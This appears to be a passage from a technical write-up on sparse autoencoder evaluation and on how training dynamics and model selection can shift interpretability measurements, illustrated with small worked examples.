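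On the artificial data with 50 features, the score was lowest when the autoencoder had the correct average of 11 active features, both for n = 12 and for n = 18. The score was almost flat just above 11, so it gives only a rough estimate of the right count. For autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b, the count indicated by the score also gave the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a labelled concept.

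A second measure can miss the same features as the penalty. If both depend only on strong activations, neither would detect features hidden at small ones. The second measure also becomes less independent as developers use it to choose between models. A developer who trains 50 models and keeps the one with the best score has optimised that score, even though it never appeared in a loss function. Reserving another measure for the final model reduces this problem.

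### Whether training can reach a freedom

A developer might reply that a freedom matters only if training can reach it easily, and there is some support for this. Gradient descent cannot reorder neurons in small steps, and Dalal and colleagues improved their robot model using a plain squared distance between activations, even though rotation could in principle have changed that distance.

The training data can also block a path. Suppose the two-neuron network starts at t = 0 and all its training inputs lie between 2 and 4. The exact path would lower the repaired L1 penalty from 3 to 0.5, but the second neuron is never active on these inputs, so it receives no gradient and can't follow the path. Instead, training can raise the output bias to about 2 and lower the first neuron's bias to match, which reduces the penalty to about 1. This change is a symmetry only on the training data. The network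 still outputs x on those inputs, but at x = 0 it now outputs 2.

The apparent difficulty of reaching one unintended way to lower the loss is little reassurance if training can easily reach another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoder started at the correct solution, but ordinary gradient descent alone moved it away because the training loss was lower elsewhere.

A measurement can also drift without any penalty causing it. Terin's equations show that the task loss alone can change the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-weight network, training in very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so it stays at 35 if the weights start at (6, 1). If a new task needs a slope of 60 instead of 6, the weights end near (8.9, 6.7), and the ratio a/b falls from 6 to 1.3. A developer monitoring this ratio would see a large change that no part of the objective rewarded.

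A developer can therefore measure reachability by running the fixed-output test with the planned optimiser, learning rate, penalty weight and number of steps. If M barely falls, that freedom is probably a low priority for that run, though the task loss may later move the network to weights from which M is easier to reduce. The result is also weak evidence about longer runs, since weight decay that barely changes the balance between two weights in 1,000 steps can remove most of the imbalance in 100,000.
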